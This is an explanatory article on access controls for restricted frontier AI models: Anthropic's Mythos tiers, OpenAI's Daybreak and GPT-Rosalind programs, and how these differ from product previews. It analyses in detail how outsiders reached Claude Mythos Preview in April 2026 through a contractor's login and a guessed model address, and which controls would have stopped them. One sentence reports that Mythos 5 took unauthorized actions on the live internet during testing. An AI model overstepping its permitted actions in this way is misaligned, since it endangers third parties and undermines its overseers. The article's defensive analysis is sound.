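# Access controls for restricted frontier AI models, and how they differ from product previews

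## How restricted access differs from a product preview

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only approved users may use because of the harm it could enable. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, each restricted models in this way. Their systems had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that could help attackers break into a bank or a hospital but could also help defenders find and fix the flaws first. The companies therefore gave access only to selected security teams, maintainers of important software and, for biology, a small number of researchers. Access controls are the rules and technical checks that limit a model to its approved users.

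Restricted access and product previews both let a few people in early, but they differ in whom the limit protects. A preview limit protects the company's product quality, server capacity and commercial secrets, while a restriction protects third parties from what a user could do with the model. The labels do little to tell the two apart. Amazon's cloud business offered one of the most closely held models of the year as a research preview, in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A month later, a restricted OpenAI model went into "limited preview", according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

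### How the programs came about

Before these models existed, Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers let people use AI systems at arm's length, through cloud services, to block dangerous uses while allowing safe ones. OpenAI began its version on 5 February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. In a trusted-access program, a lab vets users and then gives them a restricted model or reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code might come from someone who plans to patch it or someone who plans to attack it. Blocking the request would obstruct the person trying to patch the code, so OpenAI proposed to consider who was asking.

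On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. On 14 April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI initially limited the model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, but expanded the program around it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, and contrasts it with Anthropic's much smaller group of users.

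That contrast has since faded. Anthropic now uses the Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded on 6 October into three tiers, each with its own permitted work and entry requirements. It is moving the Glasswing members into this program. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for research such as authorized attacks on one's own systems. Both labs let individuals apply for the lowest tier, but only organizations can apply for the higher ones.

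### What each limit protects

The standard terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, are fairly typical for a product preview. They cover anything AWS labels "beta", "preview" or "experimental". The customer gets the product as is, for evaluation. AWS warns that it may contain bugs and advises against putting sensitive data in it. AWS owns whatever the customer reports about the product's performance. Even the existence of the preview is confidential. Access ends automatically when the finished version is released.

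Google Cloud defines its release stages similarly. In its rare "early access" releases, invited testers check whether a prototype is any good, and they may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. A preview lasts about six months on average. Neither company's definitions mention the harm a tester might do to other people.

Project Glasswing started from that worry. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, to go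 from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. The owners of machines running this software had no contract with Anthropic and no say in who used its model.

The size of the danger is open to some argument. Axios noted that some security experts consider many of the flaws AI tools find neither new nor easy to exploit. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, as he wrote on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The sceptics have a point about individual bugs, but it does little to weaken the case for the restriction. A model that finds thousands of flaws is dangerous even if only a few are serious, and the Linux case was serious.

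A product preview has no reason to continue once the product is finished, there are enough servers, and competitors already know about it, but a restriction would stay in place under the same conditions. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 involved both kinds of limit. Anthropic expected demand for Fable to be high and hard to predict, so it included the model in subscription plans for about two weeks, planned to charge separately after that, and promised to return it to the plans once capacity allowed. More servers would remove that limit. Mythos went only to Glasswing partners, with some biology researchers to follow, and would have stayed closed to the public even if Anthropic had had ample capacity.

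### What follows in practice

Most of the differences in how a lab should run the two arrangements follow from that one difference in purpose.

| Question | Product preview | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to admit? | People whose feedback or custom the company wants | People and organizations whose identity, work and security the lab has checked |
| May they share access? | The contract usually forbids it, mainly to keep the product quiet | No, unless the lab has approved that particular outside use |
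| How long does access last? | Until launch or cancellation, often some months | As long as the need and the user's good conduct last |
| What should the lab log? | Faults, performance, opinions | Who asked for what, for long enough to spot misuse |
| What does a leak cost? | Lost surprise, some computing time, embarrassment | Possibly an attack on people outside the arrangement |
| When does the limit end? | When the product is ready and the servers can cope | When safeguards can stop the dangerous uses, or withholding the model no longer gains much |

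Commercial instincts can do the most damage when a company decides who gets access to a restricted model. In a product preview, a company will naturally favour its big customers as testers, which is harmless. OpenAI warns Daybreak applicants that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. That April, OpenAI also reported giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models, so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

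The same logic applies to sharing, because vetting a firm does not vet its customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists serving customers through a product or service without explicit approval as grounds for removal. The case for logging a restricted model's use is that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this reason for keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. For example, a request to explain a flaw looks innocent by itself, but may not when it is one of four hundred that work through a single power company's systems.

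The final row is the least settled. In April, Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds that Glasswing gave defenders time to fix things before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. If the purpose of the restriction is to give defenders time, its value should fall as other models catch up, whether or not the safeguards are ready. So far, neither progress on safeguards nor competition from other models has ended the restriction. An ordinary preview would have ended at the first proper release, but Mythos Preview was followed by Mythos 5, then 5.1, then 5.2 in November, and each of them stayed restricted.

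### Restricting the safeguards instead of the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as two configurations of the same underlying model. Version 5.2 keeps this arrangement, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos available by application (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The difference is in the safeguards around the model. In the June version, separate AI systems called classifiers screened Fable's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detected any of these, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place, and the user got a notice. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such substitution, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well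 as Mythos. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners.

A lab can therefore restrict one hazard at a time. Anthropic planned to give biologists Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. The Cyber Verification Program removes cyber safeguards and keeps the biology ones. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber its own additional training, while Daybreak also reduces refusals on some of the models that everybody else uses with standard safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states the principle that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

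Customers can also use a restricted model indirectly. Since August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes and can't ask the model for anything else. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Claude Security customers have much less opportunity to do this because they see only the finished output.

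Access control is harder in one respect when the restricted model is a public model with a safeguard switched off. A lab can put a separate model on its own servers and control access to them, but here it has to protect grants, which are records in its systems that give a particular user, or part of a company, the looser treatment. If a grant is attached to the wrong account, whoever uses that account gets the restricted version.

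### Accounts, keys and sign-in

A person can use a model by signing in to an app and typing. A company's software can call the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. With each request, the software usually sends an API key, a long secret string that the lab has issued to the customer. The lab's server uses the key to identify the customer's account, then replies. An ordinary key works for anyone who has a copy.

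A business customer normally has an organization account containing subdivisions, which Anthropic calls workspaces on its developer platform and OpenAI calls projects. Each has its own members, credentials and settings. A company might keep one for its customer-service chatbot and another for its security team. Anthropic doesn't allow a Cyber Verification Program grant in the default workspace, so an administrator has to choose or create another and decide who belongs in it.

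Employees often access these accounts through single sign-on. They log in once through their employer's system, which confirms their identity to the lab and to the other services they use, so the employer can block a departing employee's new sign-ins in one place.

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what that person may use. Users often have the first without the second. Anthropic's list of common questions about its program includes why an approved customer is still blocked, and the usual remedy is to check whether an administrator has assigned the access. On most of Anthropic's business products, approval takes effect only after an administrator attaches the grant to a workspace or to a role, which is a named set of permissions for a group of employees. On individual and small-team plans, access switches on automatically, and on team plans it covers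 every user. OpenAI's Daybreak is off by default. An account owner must enable it for particular users or projects, and then the request itself must also specify it. An employee of an approved company can therefore sign in correctly and still be rightly refused at any of these points.

### Why a waiting list, a contract and a secret name are not enough

Companies running product previews tend to rely on some mix of a waiting list to keep numbers within what the servers can handle, a confidentiality agreement to discourage talk, and a model name unknown outside the company to keep casual visitors away. These measures are often adequate for a preview. If one fails, the company loses something of its own, which it was entitled to risk.

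A restricted model can endanger people outside the lab, and outsiders did use Claude Mythos Preview without authorization in April 2026. A waiting list ranks applicants by when they applied or how useful they seem, which doesn't screen out criminals. A confidentiality agreement limits disclosure, but the danger comes from use. Anthropic also disclosed Mythos Preview's existence, abilities and main partners on the first day, so little was left to keep secret. The labs' terms also forbid misuse and sharing, but a contract binds only those who signed it, and penalties after a breach can't undo an attack.

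The secret name is the weakest of the three. Software selects a model by putting its name in the request, so the name appears in code, settings files and error messages, where many people may see it. Some names are also easy to guess from earlier ones. If the server answers anyone who supplies the right name, the name works as a shared password, and the lab cannot revoke one user's access without changing the name for everyone. OpenAI prints the name of a tightly restricted model, gpt-6-cyber, in a public help article. Knowing the name doesn't give anyone access as long as the server checks on every request that the account has permission to use the model.

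## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people outside the program began using it. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members looked for unreleased AI models. They had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg News revealed their access on 21 April.

One member of the group already had a working login as a contractor for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, and as far as anyone has reported, the group didn't need to exploit a software flaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined the contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI systems. The breach had exposed some of Anthropic's conventions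 for naming and locating its models, which the group used to guess where the new one would be. The group gained access through what Anthropic called a third-party vendor environment, meaning systems that an outside supplier uses for its work with Anthropic.

The Mercor breach began when a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, another company's free library for connecting applications to AI services. The code stole credentials wherever it ran. According to Security Magazine, Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes of Mercor's data, and the breach helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview.

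Anthropic had also left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune learned of the model before its announcement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. People who collect unreleased models therefore had reason to be watching for it by launch day. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect set them a challenge.

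### What Anthropic confirmed and what others claimed

Bloomberg's account relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how the group got in or of everything it did over the previous two weeks.

In a narrower statement, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment or on its own systems. This confirmed the investigation and where the alleged access took place, but not that the access had happened. Anthropic gave the reassurance about its own systems while it was still investigating. The reassurance is also less comforting if, as Hart (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos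 breach was humiliating*, it took a reporter to uncover the access.

The contractor's role, the Mercor data and the guess, which make up the rest of the reported route, all come from Bloomberg's source. The same source claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If true, this would make the lapse considerably wider. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) attributes that claim to a member of the Discord server. A member would be well placed to know, but would also have an obvious reason to make the group sound harmless.

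Commentators then added details. Shane Fry, an executive at the security company RunSafe, told Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, that the users had reportedly simply changed a model name. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), blamed "shared credentials". Tom’s Hardware reported, in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, that the contractor got in first and then gave colleagues access. These accounts may all be compatible, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed any of them. The software blogger Kyars (2026), in *Mythos*, reviewed the published reports and found no credible source for the model's address or the exact route the users took.

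### The cut-off, and the missing explanation

The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The earliest sign that Anthropic had ended that access is *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a state agency that shares information about cyber threats. According to the bulletin, Anthropic reported that it had revoked the access and had no other access-control concerns. The bulletin is second-hand and misdates the Mythos launch by a week. It also puts the number of unauthorized users at three, while other reports mention only a small group. If it is right about the cut-off, the access lasted between two and three weeks.

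Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account. The cause, the exact date of the cut-off and any changes to the vendor's environment have not been made public.

In August, Anthropic announced security changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it made them after a different set of incidents. In three of those, Claude models running without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluation environment. In a fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Because these incidents involved what models did during authorized tests, not who could use them, the August changes are poor evidence of how Anthropic fixed the April access problem.

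### Why harmless use is limited comfort

The group told Bloomberg it had used Mythos for things like building simple websites, and had not used it for cyberattacks. Apparently, this was partly because members just wanted to play with a new model and partly because attack-related requests might have alerted Anthropic.

The second reason makes the first less reassuring, because someone who avoids dangerous requests for fear of losing access might act differently once they stop caring about access or are confident that nobody is watching. The members also would not have needed much expertise. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and woke up to complete, working exploits.

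People who show their access to a journalist are probably not typical of those who would want it. A criminal group using the same route would have kept quiet, and Tech Brew noted that other groups could have extracted dangerous knowledge without anyone noticing. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, went much further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His only evidence was how easy the access had been. That does support the more modest claim that a route hobbyists found on the first day was within reach of people with far more money and patience.

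Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start, but the group had it as early as the defenders did. The group also had it before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure and reportedly still had no access two weeks later. The group happened to use the model for websites, and the known damage is small, possibly zero. But the lapse exposed other people to whatever the group chose to do with it.

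### Which controls would have broken the chain

Any account of how the outsiders reached the model is an inference from incomplete facts. The most important unknown is whether the rest of the group used the contractor's login on their own computers or the contractor ran the model for them, because several controls would have worked in one case and failed in the other.

| Control | If others used the login on their own machines | If the contractor ran the model for them |
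|---|---|---|
| Permission check for each model | Blocks them, provided the contractor had no grant for Mythos | Same |
| Individual attribution | Blocks nobody, but identifies the login to shut off | Blocks nobody, but identifies the contractor |
| Managed device | Blocks them | Probably lets the requests through |
| Expiring credential | Blocks them once their copy expires, unless they get another | No effect while the contractor's access keeps renewing |
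| Usage alerts | Depends on what sets off the alert | Same |

**Finding the model.** Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict, and a less predictable one might have prevented this guess from succeeding. The Mercor breach was already public before 7 April, so Anthropic had some warning that its naming conventions were no longer secret. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart the failure was "entirely imaginable", which seems fair. But a new naming scheme would at most have delayed outsiders, since a breach at another supplier could leak that one too.

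A stronger sign-in check would not have stopped the contractor, who had a valid login and a real job evaluating Anthropic's models. Such checks help against a thief with a stolen password, but here the person entitled to the login was apparently part of the group.

An expiring credential has much the same weakness. If the contractor's access had lasted only an hour at a time, with a fresh credential at each renewal, one hour would still have been enough to try the model on launch day. Over the next two weeks, the system could have issued up to 336 genuine hourly credentials, because the contractor still had the job that justified them. Expiry works best against a copied credential that its new holder can't renew, so it could have cut off friends who had only a copy. It would have stopped the contractor only if each renewal had also depended on a decision about whether this person still needed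 Mythos in particular. That decision would have blocked the contractor's access, and the time limit would only have determined how often someone made it.

The best place to stop the group was probably at its request for Mythos Preview. The contractor's login was valid, but it didn't have to give access to every model. If the contractor's assignment was to test an older Claude model, for example, the login could have been limited to that model. The server would then have checked the contractor's permissions and rejected the request for Mythos Preview, even if the group had guessed its address correctly.

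Kyars infers that Anthropic had granted permission too broadly, to the vendor's environment or to the evaluation account as a whole. His reading fits press reports. If the group had to guess where the model was, presumably nobody had assigned the contractor to work on it.

However, the vendor may have had permission to evaluate Mythos. If so, a check on whether the vendor could use the model would have let the contractor in, and only a check on the particular person or project would have kept them out. This is one reason contractor environments need narrower permissions than the contractor's firm.

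Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. That is true of a rule in a contract, but much less true of a server that rejects every request without the right grant. The reports suggest that such a check was either missing or too broad.

If the other members used their own computers, a rule that only vendor-managed machines could connect would have kept them out, even with a valid login. It would have done little to stop a contractor from using a work laptop and passing the answers on. Individual attribution wouldn't have prevented either kind of sharing, but Anthropic would have known whose access to revoke and could have investigated without shutting out the vendor's whole staff. With a shared login, the records would have shown several people's activity under one name, but investigators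 could still have used that name to find the right account.

Alerts for attack-related requests would probably have missed the group, because its requests for simple websites looked like ordinary use. An alert based on who was using the model could have caught the first request. Just over fifty organizations were supposed to have Mythos, so Anthropic could have kept a list of approved accounts and investigated any request from outside it. Lindner guessed that thousands of employees at those organizations had access, which would make one unusual person harder to spot, but not an account missing from the list. Olejnik thought Anthropic should have been able to stop the access because it could log and track the use of its models.

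Such an alert relies on the same list as the permission check, and a server with that list can refuse the request. The alert is still useful if someone misconfigures the check. If Kyars is right about the cause, that is roughly what happened here, and an alert could have cut the group's access from weeks to hours.

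## Deciding who may use a restricted model

Before a server can block unauthorized users, someone at the lab must decide who is authorized. To do this, the lab defines the work it will permit, verifies who is applying, checks whether the applicant does that work, assigns the lowest access tier that covers it, and limits the number of users.

The order helps because each answer narrows the next question. A lab can't judge whether a certificate in breaking into networks is relevant until it has decided whether to allow that use. If it starts by checking names, it may admit a famous company before asking what the company wants the model for. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar sequence. A company fills in an intake form, the identity-checking firm Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable. OpenAI then confirms which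 models, users and parts of the company's account the approval covers.

### The work each tier permits

Much security work needs no special access. Anthropic points out that its public models can already review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. For work that the ordinary safeguards block, both labs base their access tiers on how closely the work resembles a real attack. The upper tiers are largely for red teams, which have an organization's permission to attack its systems and find weaknesses before criminals do.

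| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, building attack detection, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | None by default; an individual's grant covers one person |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, building attack tools, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
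| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to intrusions, validating patches | Organizations and individuals | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations | None stated |

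All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards around it. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use the same model as someone who tests power grids, but will have more requests blocked. Access is much easier to get now than in April, when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to just over fifty organizations, so it matters more that Anthropic puts each user in the right tier.

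The boundary between Defense and Red Team Access is not always clear. A Defense user may check whether a flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access. Often the most convincing way to show that a flaw is real is to write a small program that exploits it, so competent engineers could disagree about which tier covers that work. Anthropic warns that its safeguards will sometimes block permitted work while it refines them.

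Some activities are off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops responding. It seems a bank couldn't use the program to launch such an attack even against its own website.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that move money between banks. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify a company for it, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators. An applicant must show that it has authority to test systems of this kind, and must list what it can't do with Red Team Access. The second requirement is sensible because it makes the applicant base its case on the work it can't do rather than on the importance of its business.

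Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Officials may well know things about an applicant, or about current threats to a power grid, that Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials can veto an application or only advise on it. Foreign operators could also be uncomfortable describing their most sensitive testing in a review that involves another country's government.

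### How OpenAI divides access by model

OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers look much like Anthropic's lower two, but OpenAI also varies what each tier allows by model. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. Blue users can still use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra if their account includes it, but with the standard safeguards. Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as well, and makes an organization eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized security model that Blue users can't use.

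GPT-6 Cyber is in effect a third tier of access, though OpenAI doesn't call it one. OpenAI initially offers the model only to Red organizations that it has approved for that particular model and whose security setup it has verified. An organization can therefore have Red, switch it on correctly, and still have no access to GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic gives the lowest tier its strongest model and relies on safeguards to block the more dangerous requests. OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on its newest models for organizations that have passed a further review. If a dishonest person gets into the lowest tier, OpenAI's approach probably limits the damage more reliably, because that person gets reduced refusals only on older models. The drawback is that honest defenders in that tier get weaker help with any work the standard safeguards block.

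OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This presumably helps someone who maintains a software library used by thousands of companies, even if their own organization is tiny. This criterion is reasonable when places are scarce, but it measures only the benefit of admitting someone, not the risk.

### What identity checks establish

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and a phone with a camera, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The ID connects the application to a legal name, and the selfie makes it harder to apply with somebody else's ID. Together they give the lab a person to hold responsible if something goes wrong and stop someone it has removed from returning under a new email address. However, a criminal with a genuine passport can still pass these checks, and an honest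 applicant can later hand the account to a friend.

Anthropic also asks an organization for its legal name, address and business registration number, which establish that it exists. An owner or administrator of the organization's account must submit the application, which is some evidence that the request comes from the organization rather than an employee acting alone. But registering a company is easy in many countries, and a registration number is little evidence of what the company does.

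There is a larger gap between vetting the organization and vetting its users. Anthropic asks for verification details about the organization and the person applying, and the organization's administrators then add everyone else. With Red Team Access, Anthropic could have checked the identity of only one person, with the company vouching for another 74.

Anthropic narrows this gap in the upper two tiers by requiring background checks and by letting administrators add only members of the team described in the application. Neither rule applies to Defense Access. Even in the upper tiers, the company attests that it carries out the checks, and a check that finds no past convictions can't rule out that someone plans to misuse the model. Nothing reported about the contractor in the April incident suggests that a background check would have raised a concern.

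### Testing the claimed need

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. A company with its own red team has to prove that it runs a serious security program, name the team and its lead, and give the team's approximate headcount. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It needs evidence of the team's skill, which could be professional certifications, public research or conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive details removed.

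A certification such as OSCP, whose exam requires candidates to break into practice machines, shows that a person can do offensive security work. An applicant who claims to run a red team but employs nobody with this skill deserves some suspicion. But attackers need the same skill, so the certificate is evidence that the applicant has a use for the model, but very weak evidence of what that use is.

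Credits for finding vulnerabilities are slightly better evidence of conduct. Entries in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known software flaws, can credit whoever found them. A firm with a credit has found at least one real flaw and seen it disclosed, when it could have kept it secret or sold it to attackers. However, the employee who found the flaw may have left, and the firm may have found others that it didn't report. Public AI models can also help people find flaws now, so a single credit probably takes less skill to earn than it used to.

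In a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that the company manages information security according to an international standard. Either one makes it more likely that the company can protect its logins, but doesn't prove that it has a red team, and the audit may not have covered the computers the red team uses. In place of the report or certificate, Anthropic will accept a bug bounty program, in which the company pays outsiders to report flaws in its products, if the program has run for at least a year.

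Prior authorization separates a legitimate test from a crime, since the technical steps can be identical. It is also the hardest requirement for a lab to check. An applicant confirms on the form that it will have permission for each test, including tests that nobody has planned yet. When a request to attack a server arrives months later, the model usually can't identify the server's owner. The confirmation does at least let the lab ask a user who behaves suspiciously for the paperwork, and remove them if there isn't any.

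Anthropic's written requirements for specialist testing firms are less demanding. A firm can submit any one of four credentials held in its own name: a recent CVE credit, an accreditation for security testing, full membership in FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or authority to assign entries in the CVE catalogue. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and show recent work for a client. The one-year rule should prevent someone from setting up a company and applying immediately, but anyone willing to wait a year could still meet it.

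The CVE credit looks like the weakest qualification for access. A front company could find one real flaw, report it responsibly, and then present the same kind of evidence as an honest testing firm. Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask for more, and probably should when a firm has only a CVE credit. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually won't be enough.

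### A security department of sixty

Suppose a company's security department has 60 people. Eight of them attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The other 52 watch for intrusions, analyse malware and get flaws fixed. The company uses Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which lets it assign different tiers to different employees.

The eight should get Red Team Access, and the 52 should get Defense Access, which covers their work. Nobody should get Specialized Access unless the company runs something like a payment network and the eight can identify authorized tests that Red Team Access still blocks. Most employees outside the department don't need any of these grants, though Anthropic suggests Defense Access for developers who do security work.

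The company can't give all 60 people Red Team Access, although that would be simpler and within the limit of 75. Anthropic lets an organization add only people on the team named in its application, and the company has told Anthropic that its red team has about eight members. To add the other 52, it would have to misdescribe their jobs.

The rule is worth having because a single Red Team grant for the department would give a thief looking for a login that can produce exploits 60 targets instead of eight. Problems would also be harder to notice. If a malware analyst with Defense Access starts trying to develop exploits, the safeguards should block at least some of those requests, whereas with Red Team Access the requests would go through and look like ordinary work for that tier.

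Giving all 60 people Defense Access would also be wrong, because it would block the eight from doing their main job. They might then turn to a downloadable model that no lab monitors.

On Anthropic's developer platform, every organization administrator counts toward the seat cap in the upper two tiers, whether or not they do any testing. If this company used that platform and had five administrators outside the red team, it would need 13 seats. If it enrolled all 60 people in the department and had 16 administrators outside it, it would need 76 seats. That would exceed the cap, and every workspace would lose its access under the program until the company removed somebody.

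For a team of eight, the named-team rule almost entirely determines who gets access, because a cap of 75 is far above the team's size. The cap matters more for a large testing firm, or when an applicant has lied about its team, since it limits how many people can gain access through the lie.

With OpenAI, the natural split is Red for the eight and Blue for the 52 defenders, with GPT-6 Cyber only if OpenAI has separately approved the company for it. But OpenAI says that a person with Blue can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra if their workspace or API organization has approval for Red. Without that approval, Blue leaves the standard safeguards on those models. The defenders would therefore get fewer refusals on those three models because of their colleagues' approval, though not the Cyber models or reduced refusals on GPT-6.2. The company could presumably prevent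 the extra access by keeping the defenders in a workspace without Red approval.

### When the hazard is biological

The labs run separate programs for biology, and approval for cybersecurity work doesn't extend to them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program but doesn't list what they must prove. OpenAI has published more detail.

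OpenAI's most capable biology models belong to a family called GPT-Rosalind. When the first one launched in April, OpenAI limited it to organizations that worked to improve human health, did legitimate research, and maintained strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The model was also a research preview at the time. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the preview ended on 11 September, but the model stayed within the trusted-access program.

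GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suitable for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organizations can use. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though it is the less powerful tier. Perhaps this is because OpenAI knows less about Discovery's users.

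Researchers who don't need GPT-Rosalind can apply for looser restrictions on OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission.

These biology routes admit only organizations and laboratories, whereas a bug hunter working alone can apply for Daybreak Blue. An academic lab at an American university applies for GPT-Rosalind through its principal investigator (the scientist in charge) or another designated lead. Approval for one lab doesn't cover other people with an email address from the same university. Requiring an institution seems more reasonable in biology than in cybersecurity. Volunteers working alone maintain a good deal of important software, whereas risky biology mostly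 happens in laboratories that already have safety rules and someone responsible for enforcing them.

Need is harder to test in biology than in cybersecurity because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. The owner of a server can agree to an attack on it, and a careful tester can keep the damage there. For biology, OpenAI therefore looks at the institution doing the work. Its *Life science research special access program*, which describes less restricted access for select institutions, lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI weighs.

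The test of institutional mission can catch an accounting firm that wants help with viruses, but is much less useful for a virology institute, whose mission could cover both harmless and dangerous experiments. OpenAI's form for mainline models puts more weight on the people inside the institution. Applicants declare which protections they have, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must also agree to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI is relying on the institution to watch its own staff, which is more realistic than expecting an AI lab's reviewers to judge every scientist, but works only if the institution does it.

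Some evidence suggests that a research background is not enough to justify access. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases involving dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The users were researchers, and Anthropic banned accounts in response. According to the article, their work could have aided weapons development, though this doesn't show that they wanted a weapon. Even so, the cases weaken the argument for treating a scientific background as reassuring when deciding whom to admit.

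Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers biological misuse and six other kinds of misuse, and only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Careful admission may have kept bad actors away from Mythos, but far fewer people could use it than could use Anthropic's other models, so there would have been fewer cases anyway.

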